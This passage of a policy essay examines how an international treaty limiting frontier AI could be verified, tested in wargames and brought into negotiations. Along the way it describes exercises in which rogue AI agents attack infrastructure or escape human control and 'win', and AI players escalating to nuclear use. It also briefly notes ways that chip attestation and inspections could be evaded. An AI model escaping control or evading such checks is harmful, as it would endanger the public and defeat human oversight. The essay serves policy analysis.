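**Hardware attestation.** A chip can also report on itself, signing its reports with its own secret key. To prove its location, it answers signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server that sent the signal. But anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a capable state. They suggest sealing each chip in a box with a secure processor that monitors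 it, and designing the box to destroy the chip if someone opens it. The best test is to give a rival state's engineers such a box to attack.

Each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the secure processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this need for trust by recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. The record is raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, and inspectors would need further methods to decide whether that use was lawful.

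Attestation could also close a gap in Trager's proposal, which relies on the firms that rent out computing power to report violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that computing on the owner's premises involves no intermediary. A developer with its own data centre would have no outside firm to report it, but its chips could still do so.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal things that no sensor detects, such as the purpose of an experiment. American securities law gives whistleblowers a share of the penalties. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and the three people who exposed it later received $83 million. A state can keep a project small, watch its staff and cut them off from foreigners, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. The team could test such interviews by asking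 volunteers to hide a made-up project from experienced inspectors.

Limits on research depend heavily on this kind of evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check compliance with such limits and warns that publishing these methods could help people evade the limits. Teams that test verification will therefore have to keep some results secret.

Combining verification layers raises the chance of detection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellites have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, energy records 20 percent and whistleblowers 40 percent. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds the site is 66 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6). But an underground site inside a power station might be hidden from both satellites and energy records, which would leave only the 40 percent chance that a whistleblower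 reveals it.

### Three inspections or seven

No combination of methods gives complete certainty, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty they will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

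Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. A rough calculation shows why neither could have. Suppose seismographs record ten suspicious tremors a year, one of which is a secret test. Three random inspections have a 30 percent chance of finding it, and seven have a 70 percent chance. If Moscow would gain 10 points from undetected cheating and lose 20 from exposure, deterring it requires a 33 percent chance of detection, so three inspections are slightly too few. If it would lose 30, a 25 percent chance is sufficient, and three are enough. Seismologists can estimate the number of tremors, but the number of inspections needed also depends on how much exposure would hurt Moscow, which only politicians can judge.

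Inspections also let in spies, which gives governments one reason to want fewer of them. Inspectors who check what AI chips are doing could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites serve its military and how its best laboratory works. Better software increases this danger because it can extract more secrets from the same data. A country that fears this will disclose less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads its rival to demand more access. Daley therefore proposes letting inspected countries check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

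Opponents of a treaty can use any remaining doubt about verification. A bomb exploded in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of the test ban argued as if the Soviets could do this easily, while supporters pointed out how difficult it would be. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly argue as if it were easy to hide training by spreading it over hundreds of small sites. This is possible, but it would be easier for some than for others.

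Drafters can make this argument more productive by writing the standard into the treaty. For example, the treaty might require the verification system to detect any undeclared run above 10²⁵ FLOP within 60 days, with a probability of at least 50 percent. A parliament might reject those numbers, but critics would have to propose others, and engineers could test whether the system met the standard.

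Daley wants this testing to start before governments commit to positions. The Group of Scientific Experts offers a precedent, having spent two decades testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 have no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), so joint tests would have to start almost from scratch.

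### Is restraint rational?

Verification helps only if both powers see some benefit in restraint. Martin and Kelly argued in November 2026 that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each power. Boris Babic and Brian Wong reach a similar view in Fortune (2026) by comparing AI to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each hunter prefers to stay for the stag if the other stays, but a hunter who expects the other to leave is better off going after a rabbit.

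*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by defecting even if the other cooperates. Cooperation would bring both countries the most growth, but in a single round they end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game and adding powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Adding a shared risk of catastrophe could create the conditions for cooperation.

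The disagreement is therefore largely about what governments expect winning to bring. The government that valued dominance at 100 points needed an 83 percent chance of detection to deter it. If it also saw a 40 percent chance that its AI would escape control and cost it 100 points, the secret run would be worth only 20 points on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100), and a 50 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If it put the chance of losing control at 50 percent, the run would be worth nothing and it would comply without inspectors.

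Neither government seems to think this way yet. War on the Rocks quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Both governments also say they worry about the risks, but their public statements suggest they still highly value getting ahead.

The strongest opposition comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They consider computing time, model parameters and engineering talent equally unsuitable for inspections or limits.

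They also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would let Chinese firms ignore it. They also argue that a slowdown would help China catch up in advanced models and chips, where it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They propose instead that the United States move as fast as possible while it and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise.

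Dodge and Hochberg are right about how people use AI, because someone can copy a model's parameters in minutes, and no register of chips would show who has a copy or what they do with it. A cap on training is easier to verify, because large training runs need thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want to control the chips already in circulation, which would require finding them. Their examples of smuggled servers and Chinese access through cloud services are problems for a policy of denial as well as for a treaty.

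The point about cheating is harder to answer because the simple formula uses the same p for everyone, while journalists, courts and whistleblowers would probably expose an American violation sooner than a Chinese one. Martin and Kelly think outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development. To support that claim, a drafting team would have to estimate p separately for each party and rely on methods that work equally well in both countries, such as counting chips and sealing processors in with them. The treaty isn't ready if either party's p is too low to deter it from cheating.

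Denial has the advantage of not needing China's consent, but it probably won't last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the allies' hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. Once China can make enough advanced chips of its own, the United States would lose much of its leverage, and without an agreement its inspectors would have no right to count those chips.

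## Testing a draft in role-played exercises

Drafters can calculate that a one-in-three chance of detection should deter a certain government, but not whether ministers would believe the inspectors or how many weeks the ministers would argue before acting. To find out, a team can run a tabletop exercise, in which people play governments or companies and decide what to do as events unfold. People often call it a wargame when the teams compete and an umpire rules on what their moves achieve.

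Players in an exercise read a clause in a hurry, with instructions to protect their own side, so they can find ambiguities that the drafters miss because they already know what they meant. For example, if a draft gives an accused party five days to explain itself, the accused team might wait until the fifth day and reply with a question, and its accusers might disagree about whether that counts as an explanation. The drafters would then know that the clause has to define a sufficient answer.

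Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that a wargame is valuable for showing how and why people decide, as well as what they decide. They consider the debrief essential because players explain their reasoning there. For example, a player might say that she never asked for an inspection because she couldn't tell from the draft treaty's text who was allowed to request one.

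### Playing a draft treaty

On 27 April 2026, students in Washington negotiated a fictional treaty on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, ran the exercise, and its policy director chaired the talks and described them in *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026). Five teams played the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Each received a draft treaty, a list of its country's aims and red lines, and instructions from its government.

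All five agreed from the start that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They still had no treaty after two and a half hours, and most thought more time would not have helped. The hardest clause let each state choose from a list of ways to reassure the others. Some players liked this flexibility, but others thought it left too much room for cheating. Near the end, somebody proposed requiring states to use several methods but letting them choose which ones. The idea attracted interest but no consensus. A real drafting team could print it beside the original clause as an alternative.

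Several players found their own governments harder to deal with than their rivals. The American team needed strict verification to satisfy Congress, but it also had to protect American companies from foreign inspectors. Research at Uppsala University (2026) suggests that the organisers were right to include the home governments. The researchers found that a treaty's design is a very weak predictor of whether states will follow through, and they suspect that domestic politics matters more. If delegations in an exercise can agree without consulting anyone at home, the treaty will look easier to conclude than it is.

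The students tested whether states would accept a text. A method presented at a UN technology forum in July 2026 is meant to test whether a text would work once in force. Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University developed it, according to ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026). People from governments, companies, universities, civil society and armed forces take part from different time zones, and the organisers expose a treaty clause to hostile moves, splits between allies and sudden shocks. The organisers want to see whether the clause still works under these conditions, whereas an ordinary tabletop exercise tests who responds and how fast.

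The developers say that no equivalent method exists, although the students in Washington had tested a draft treaty in a role-play ten weeks earlier. The method is a good idea, but it still lacks published evidence. ITU's description includes no results, such as a clause that failed or a revision that fixed a problem.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Most published AI exercises examine how a government should respond to an emergency and don't include a treaty. RAND's "Day After AGI" games are the largest series of this kind. Each game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually play the senior officials who advise the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, which worsens in a second turn. Notetakers record what the players disagreed about and what they wished the government had prepared.

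Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran one of these scenarios four times in 2025 and described it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

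In the first turn, the best response depended on who the attacker was. If it was China, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which they could hardly seek while preparing to fight China. Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

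If an emergency clause applies only after the parties have established the cause, they lose the first week of their response, but if it applies immediately, a government may have to share data about an attack with the country it suspects. A treaty exercise could show how much data officials would actually share.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which a Chinese influence campaign exploits American anger about AI and ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. In these games, too, players struggled to decide who was behind events quickly enough to respond.

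*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes role-played exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers had some influence over the developer, but using that influence meant admitting that they had backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on the first company no longer helped.

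The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also needed help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow. Both problems suggest that governments should settle emergency agreements in advance. The exercises could not show whether such agreements would work, because the players didn't have one. In a simple follow-up, organizers could give half of the groups a ready-made agreement and see whether they use it.

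One of RAND's scenarios comes closer to the choice behind a treaty. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

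RAND has also run ten games about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*), and 26 about losing control of AI (*Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*). The five reports cover 53 games in total. These games show that an organisation can repeat a short exercise many times, but all of their scenarios are about responding to a crisis, not about keeping or breaking an agreement.

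### Playing out the race

Some games cover the competition that a treaty is meant to restrain. RAND's Breakwater explores when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI programme. It also explores how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players take. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents its conclusions as initial observations and hypotheses, since the team has only begun to play the game.

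Breakwater would suit a test of the article in MIRI's draft that allows a party to attack a project trying to build superintelligence. Some groups could play the exercise with that article and others without it. If the groups with the article attacked more often, or earlier, the drafters would have a reason to reconsider their claim that such an article limits the use of force.

In another game, Intelligence Rising, separate teams play governments and AI companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) draws on the experience of people who ran the game 43 times over four years. Companies usually end up racing, and they often stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Governments that fall behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. Because companies may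 mislead governments about safety, a treaty exercise should include company teams that know things the governments don't.

The AI Futures Project's exercises come closest to testing a pause. One participant has described two of them. In one, the American government was competent, took the danger seriously and led an international pause, much as in the Plan A scenario, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was competent and took the danger seriously, while the United States and the companies behaved as the players expected them to in real life. No pause succeeded, and the AIs won easily.

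The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposed the pause, it could probably have won the race without one, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China could not even persuade Brazil to back a counterproposal. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried. On this account, the same treaty text could succeed or fail depending on who proposes it.

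That is plausible, but the evidence is one person's account of one game of each type. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and one person involved thought China could have pushed harder for a deal. The person playing the AIs also drew the AIs' goals from a range of harmful and harmless ones, so another draw might have led to a different ending.

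In the second game, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, so each month of Taiwan's chip production made up a larger share of what was left. Drafters who concentrate on registering existing chips should check that their clause on new production would still work after such an attack.

### A design for testing the text

A treaty team can start from RAND's format, but the exercise will need a full day because players have to learn the text and then play under its rules for a while. The design below uses 14 players.

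The organisers print a short version of the draft treaty, with numbered clauses on the training cap, registration of chip clusters, inspections, changes to the cap, and withdrawal. Players can change the wording only through the treaty's amendment procedure. If players ask what a clause means, the organisers write down the question but do not answer it, because real governments would have to work out the meaning themselves.

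In the exercise, the United States and China get three players each: a negotiator, a security official and someone who speaks for Congress or the party leadership. A state that supplies chips, a state without frontier AI and the treaty's technical body get two players each. Two more players each run an AI company. Every team receives a private sheet with its aims, its red lines and a secret. For example, one company might already know how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power.

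**Introduce three events.** Each puts different clauses under pressure.

| Event | What everybody learns | What only some players know | Clauses it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected violation | Satellite images show heavy cooling equipment on an unregistered building | Whether the building holds 10,000 AI chips or frozen food | Inspections, deadlines and penalties |
| Algorithmic leap | Researchers publish a method that cuts the computing needed tenfold | One company has used the method for months | Changes to the cap, and emergency powers |
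| Withdrawal | One power announces that it is leaving | Whether it is preparing to race or only wants better terms | Notice, surrender of chips, and what the remaining parties may do |

The building should hold chips in half of the runs and food in the other half. If the teams impose penalties in both cases, the inspection clause does not protect honest countries.

In some runs, the departing power should suspend its participation instead of withdrawing. Finke recounts that Russia did this with New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, after accusing Washington of violations. A withdrawal clause that requires a year's notice and the surrender of chips may have no effect on a government that says it is still a party but stops admitting inspectors.

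**Two notetakers record each clause that a team invokes.** They note the team's purpose, the result and how long it took. Suppose the Chinese team cites the inspection clause to demand a visit "promptly", and the American team cites the same word to ask for three more weeks. The drafters then know that the clause needs a numerical deadline. The log should also include clauses that nobody uses and moments when a team looks for a rule that the text doesn't contain.

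In the debrief, players should explain their decisions before the organisers reveal the secrets. Otherwise, a player who learns that the building held frozen food may wrongly remember having had doubts all along.

**The organisers should repeat the exercise with other players and choose at random which groups get the treaty.** The comparison groups get the same roles and events but have only ordinary diplomacy, sanctions and force. If they settle the dispute over the building just as quickly, the inspection clause adds little. CSIS, an American think tank, used a randomised design of this kind in crisis games in 2023 (*Algorithmic Stability*).

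A team needs to run the exercise with many groups to show that a treaty improves the outcome. Suppose four of five groups with the treaty avoid a race, compared with two of five without it. Even if the treaty made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26 percent of the time. With 20 groups of each type and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 1 percent, but the exercise then needs 560 players.

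Finding flaws in a draft takes far fewer runs than measuring how well the treaty works. If players exploit a loophole in one run out of five on average, there is a 67 percent chance that they will exploit it at least once in five runs. A team that can do only five runs should look for faults in the text and make no claim about whether the treaty works overall.

### How far to trust the results

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, observe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables. They blame the cost more than the designers. Players' backgrounds are especially hard to control.

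The robot-insurgency exercise, for example, had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. One run had a single official and nine junior analysts among its 12 players, while another had only officials. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. If two groups had behaved differently, nobody could have told whether the cause was the mix of players or the changes to the scenario. This did little harm in an exercise meant to collect ideas, but it would spoil a comparison between two versions of a treaty.

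Players' beliefs about AI matter at least as much as their jobs. In the Two Moonshots games, players' views on safety and on the advantage of being first shaped what they recommended. An organiser who invited only people worried about superintelligence would probably find that a strict treaty works well. Before play, each participant should write down how dangerous they think AI is and how much they think the winner of a race would gain, so that the organisers can put a mixture of views in every group.

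Nationality is another problem, because Americans who play China act on an American idea of China. Participants in Track II dialogues could fill some of these roles. Chinese participants might not want to act out a violation by their own government, but they could play the United States while Americans play China, and each side could correct how the other portrays its government.

League and Dawson also warn that games give players a strong bias toward action. A player who has given up a day for the exercise will want to use the inspection clause, whereas a real government might wait for months. Organisers can reduce this bias by making "do nothing" an official move and by including turns in which nothing happens. The time limit can have the opposite effect, with players achieving less than real negotiators would. Negotiators may have years to settle a verification clause, so players' failure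 to agree on one in an afternoon is weak evidence that states would reject it.

The result of an exercise also depends on the umpire's assumptions. In the satellite case, the umpire has to decide whether inspectors find a hidden data centre. Lowering the chance per monthly check from 20 to 5 percent cuts the chance of finding it within six months from 74 to 26 percent. The treaty may look strong or weak simply because of the number the umpire chose. A careful team takes its figures from technical tests of verification, publishes them before play, rolls dice to decide whether each check succeeds, and repeats the exercise with less favourable odds.

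Sponsors can also distort an exercise. A working group of wargaming professionals warned in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) that deception can enter at every phase, starting with the sponsor's first contact with the organisers. The group also said that a valid game requires honest and complete reporting. An organisation that tests its own treaty has a reason to want good results. The AI Futures Project, for instance, both recommends Plan A and runs exercises on it. Its results may still be right, but another organisation, preferably one that doubts the treaty, should run the same exercise. Both should say in advance what would count as failure.

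### Roles played by AI

Human players are expensive, so organisers have begun to give some roles to AI. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The game, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), started with a Russian drilling platform anchored under naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The AI's instructions listed Russia's priorities, weighted its institutions and penalised escalation.

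The AI pursued consistent aims over several turns and combined different kinds of pressure. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who wanted restraint. An opponent that can divide allies would be useful in a treaty exercise, where the other parties have to agree on a response to cheating.

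The players and four outside experts found its Russia too reasonable, however. It never made a direct nuclear threat, approached another leader privately or overreacted to humiliation. Wolfe suggests that the escalation penalty rewarded caution and that language models tend to give rational, consensus-style answers. The instructions also described Russia's institutions but not how its leader behaves. A treaty that held against this opponent might still fail if a real leader acted out of pride or fear.

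The AI's poor explanations are a more serious weakness for testing a text. It described what a move achieved but not why it preferred that move to others, and those reasons are much of what drafters want from an exercise. It also made factual errors. It cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea to justify a "safety zone" around the platform, but the Latvian representative pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones.

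In a treaty exercise, someone could log an invented reading like that as an ambiguity in the draft. But governments make dubious legal claims too, and this one complicated NATO's response. So the umpire should check every clause that an AI cites, let deliberate misreadings through and remove plain mistakes.

Nobody compared the AI with Russian officials, so the only evidence on its realism is expert opinion about a single game. The institute also used ChatGPT 4.0, which was already dated. A newer model would probably make fewer factual errors, though it would still need instructions about the leader's character.

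Small changes to such instructions can matter a great deal. League and Dawson had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. But a treaty team that tells its AI negotiator to "win" may get a very different result from one that tells it to "protect national security".

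Running the game a thousand times doesn't solve this, because every copy of a model has the same biases. A team has to vary the model and the wording of its instructions, then compare the results with outside evidence, such as games with human players. Models may also repeat history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

Reports of AI games also need careful reading. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI models play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. Panda and Reddie write that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games, and actual use was less common. A treaty team can avoid such confusion by defining each outcome before the exercise starts,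 including what counts as a violation or a collapse.

Panda and Reddie think games played only by AI provide data about AI models, not about people. They would use AI to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information and find patterns in transcripts. League and Dawson agree that these uses are valuable. But they expect people to make more and more decisions with AI, so they want games to include it as a decision-maker. Treaty negotiators will probably consult AI too, which is a good reason to let human teams use it as an adviser during an exercise.

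People and AI can also share the roles. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, have designed games in which people play alongside or against AI characters (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025, *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*). In a treaty exercise, AI could play the dozens of smaller states that organisers can't afford to staff with people, while people play the powers whose decisions matter most.

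A language model that plays a role in the exercise should not also be the umpire. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that a language model in an open-ended game can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If a model invents a way to hide chips and then rules that it works, the drafters have learned nothing about inspections. Matlin argues that no game of this kind should inform policy unless outsiders can audit its safety case, a documented argument that the results are safe to use for that purpose.

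Searching for loopholes depends much less on realism. A team could have several AI models attack the draft in hundreds of cheap games, collect every trick they find, and ask lawyers and engineers which ones would work. If a company could evade the training cap by renting chips through 50 subsidiaries, it doesn't matter whether the AI that found the trick behaved like a real company. The team can then give the best tricks to human players and see whether the other parties notice them, how long they argue about them, and which clauses they use to respond.

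## From model text to official negotiations

A draft that holds up in an exercise is still only a proposal by private individuals. Diplomats negotiate over texts that governments submit, so the drafters need someone in a government to take up theirs.

### How a draft gains standing

The simplest way to move a model treaty toward official negotiations is to find a state that will sponsor it. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to circulate a text under an item on the General Assembly's agenda. UN staff then give it a document number, translate it and send it to every member state. Circulation doesn't commit any state to the text, and the UN doesn't endorse it by circulating it. But diplomats can then cite the text in debates, and a foreign ministry that would ignore a think tank's report may have to tell its delegation how to respond to the draft.

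A model text has much more influence if the negotiating mandate refers to it, though the wording matters. If governments agree to negotiate "on the basis of" the text, any delegation that dislikes a clause has to persuade the others to remove it. Agreeing only to "take into account" the text leaves them free to write a new draft.

A chair can also copy language from the model treaty. Chairs often write the first version of a rolling text, a draft they revise after each round of comments, and they have little time to do it. A chair who needs a rule for counting FLOP across several training runs, for example, could use a paragraph that engineers and lawyers have already tried to evade. The chair doesn't have to mention where it came from, so the drafters may never be able to prove that they influenced the result. They can make copying easier by writing paragraphs that still work without the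 rest of the treaty.

### Three earlier drafts

| Draft | Who wrote it | Who took it up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, 1997, revised 2007 | Lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts outside government | Costa Rica, later with Malaysia | The UN circulated it, but states never negotiated it |
| Proposed convention on crimes against humanity, 2010 | Legal scholars and former judges and officials | The UN's International Law Commission, which wrote its own articles | Treaty conference planned for 2028 and 2029 |
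| Drafts of the mine-ban treaty, 1996–97 | Austrian diplomats | Austria, Canada and a group of like-minded states | States adopted the treaty in September 1997 |

The nuclear draft followed an advisory opinion of July 1996, in which the International Court of Justice found that states must pursue nuclear disarmament talks in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Under the draft, nuclear powers would take their weapons off alert, withdraw them from deployment, separate the warheads from the missiles, disable the warheads and finally place the nuclear material under international control. Costa Rica had the UN circulate the text in November 1997, and the revised version followed in early 2008.

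That October, the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, called the draft "a good point of departure". It also had a sponsor and a document number, but the nuclear powers had not decided to disarm, and none wanted to negotiate a detailed plan for doing so.

In 2017, 122 states without nuclear weapons voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It is much shorter than the model convention and leaves most of the details of elimination and verification for later. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined since.

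The second draft covered crimes against humanity, such as widespread murder or torture of civilians. States had a treaty on preventing and punishing genocide but no equivalent for these crimes. A group led by Leila Sadat, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, consulted about 250 experts and published a full draft convention in 2010. The International Law Commission, a body of 34 jurists elected by the General Assembly, began work on the subject in 2014 and finished its own articles in 2019.

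A few governments then delayed the articles in the Assembly's legal committee, which usually decides by consensus. In December 2024 the Assembly agreed to hold a treaty conference, with sessions in 2028 and 2029. On that timetable, the treaty would be finished 19 years after the experts' draft. The experts helped get the subject onto the UN's agenda, but governments are negotiating over the commission's text.

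The mine ban began after a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened the rules on landmines in May 1996 but failed to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote a draft, collected comments from other governments and campaigners, and revised it. When formal negotiations opened in Oslo in September 1997, delegations were working from the third Austrian version.

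The organisers set up the Oslo talks so that objectors could not block them. States had to endorse the aim of a total ban before they could take part fully, and delegations could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for its landmines in Korea and a delay before some duties took effect. Austria and the other states refused, which kept the text strict, but the United States, the most powerful state at the talks, did not sign.

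Drafting quality explains little of the difference, since the nuclear text was at least as detailed as the Austrian one. Austria and Canada were prepared to run a negotiation themselves, with a deadline and a voting rule, whereas Costa Rica could only ask others to start one. The demands also differed. Many armies could do without landmines, and many countries had already outlawed crimes against humanity domestically, but the nuclear draft would have required the strongest states to give up the weapons they valued most. A cap on AI training would require something similar.

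Three cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most. Four yes-or-no factors, such as an active sponsor, a deadline, a voting rule and a modest demand, can combine in 16 ways, and three cases cover at most three of those combinations. People also remember these drafts because governments responded to them. Nobody keeps a list of model treaties that no government ever answered, so most such texts may well have fared worse than the nuclear convention.

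Even a successful treaty can later lose members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have recently left the mine-ban treaty, which Russia never joined. A treaty without a major power may hold only as long as its members don't feel threatened by that power.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW is also where governments have come closest to negotiating a treaty on one use of AI, autonomous weapons, which they have discussed there for more than a decade. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, says these weapons are commonly described as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, explains that the CCW dates from 1980 and is itself a framework convention, with five protocols on subjects such as blinding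 lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons would form a sixth protocol.

Parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a negotiation. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking one at the 2021 review conference. The conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, with ten days of meetings in 2022.

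A 2023 mandate required a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). This let delegations work on the wording of rules without first settling the hardest question, which was whether the rules would be binding.

In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text built from states' proposals and the group's earlier work. He divided it into boxes, each about one element of a possible instrument. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) describes a week in September 2025 when the chair proposed a new version of the first box and delegations discussed it on the Thursday. The next day they discussed wording on the weapons' critical functions from a non-state organisation, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

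The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised the result at a preparatory meeting, which a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. The agreed elements cover:

- what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- how the existing laws of war apply
- the human judgement and control needed to obey those laws
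- ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life
- who is responsible when something goes wrong

This was more than the group had ever agreed on before, but the text was weakened in the last week. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, says the United States and Russia weakened it. Russia told the same preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

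By August, more than 70 governments had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate. Under it, a group open to all parties would negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027, building on the September elements, and submit a draft at that year's annual meeting. The proposal left any prohibitions to the negotiation, which gave both opponents and supporters fewer clauses to dispute.

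The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without that mandate. Governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and a group of experts will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

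Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate", according to an AP report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate is firmer than the 2021 one because it sets a date and has an instrument as its goal. But the consensus rule still applies, so a single state can block a binding protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026.

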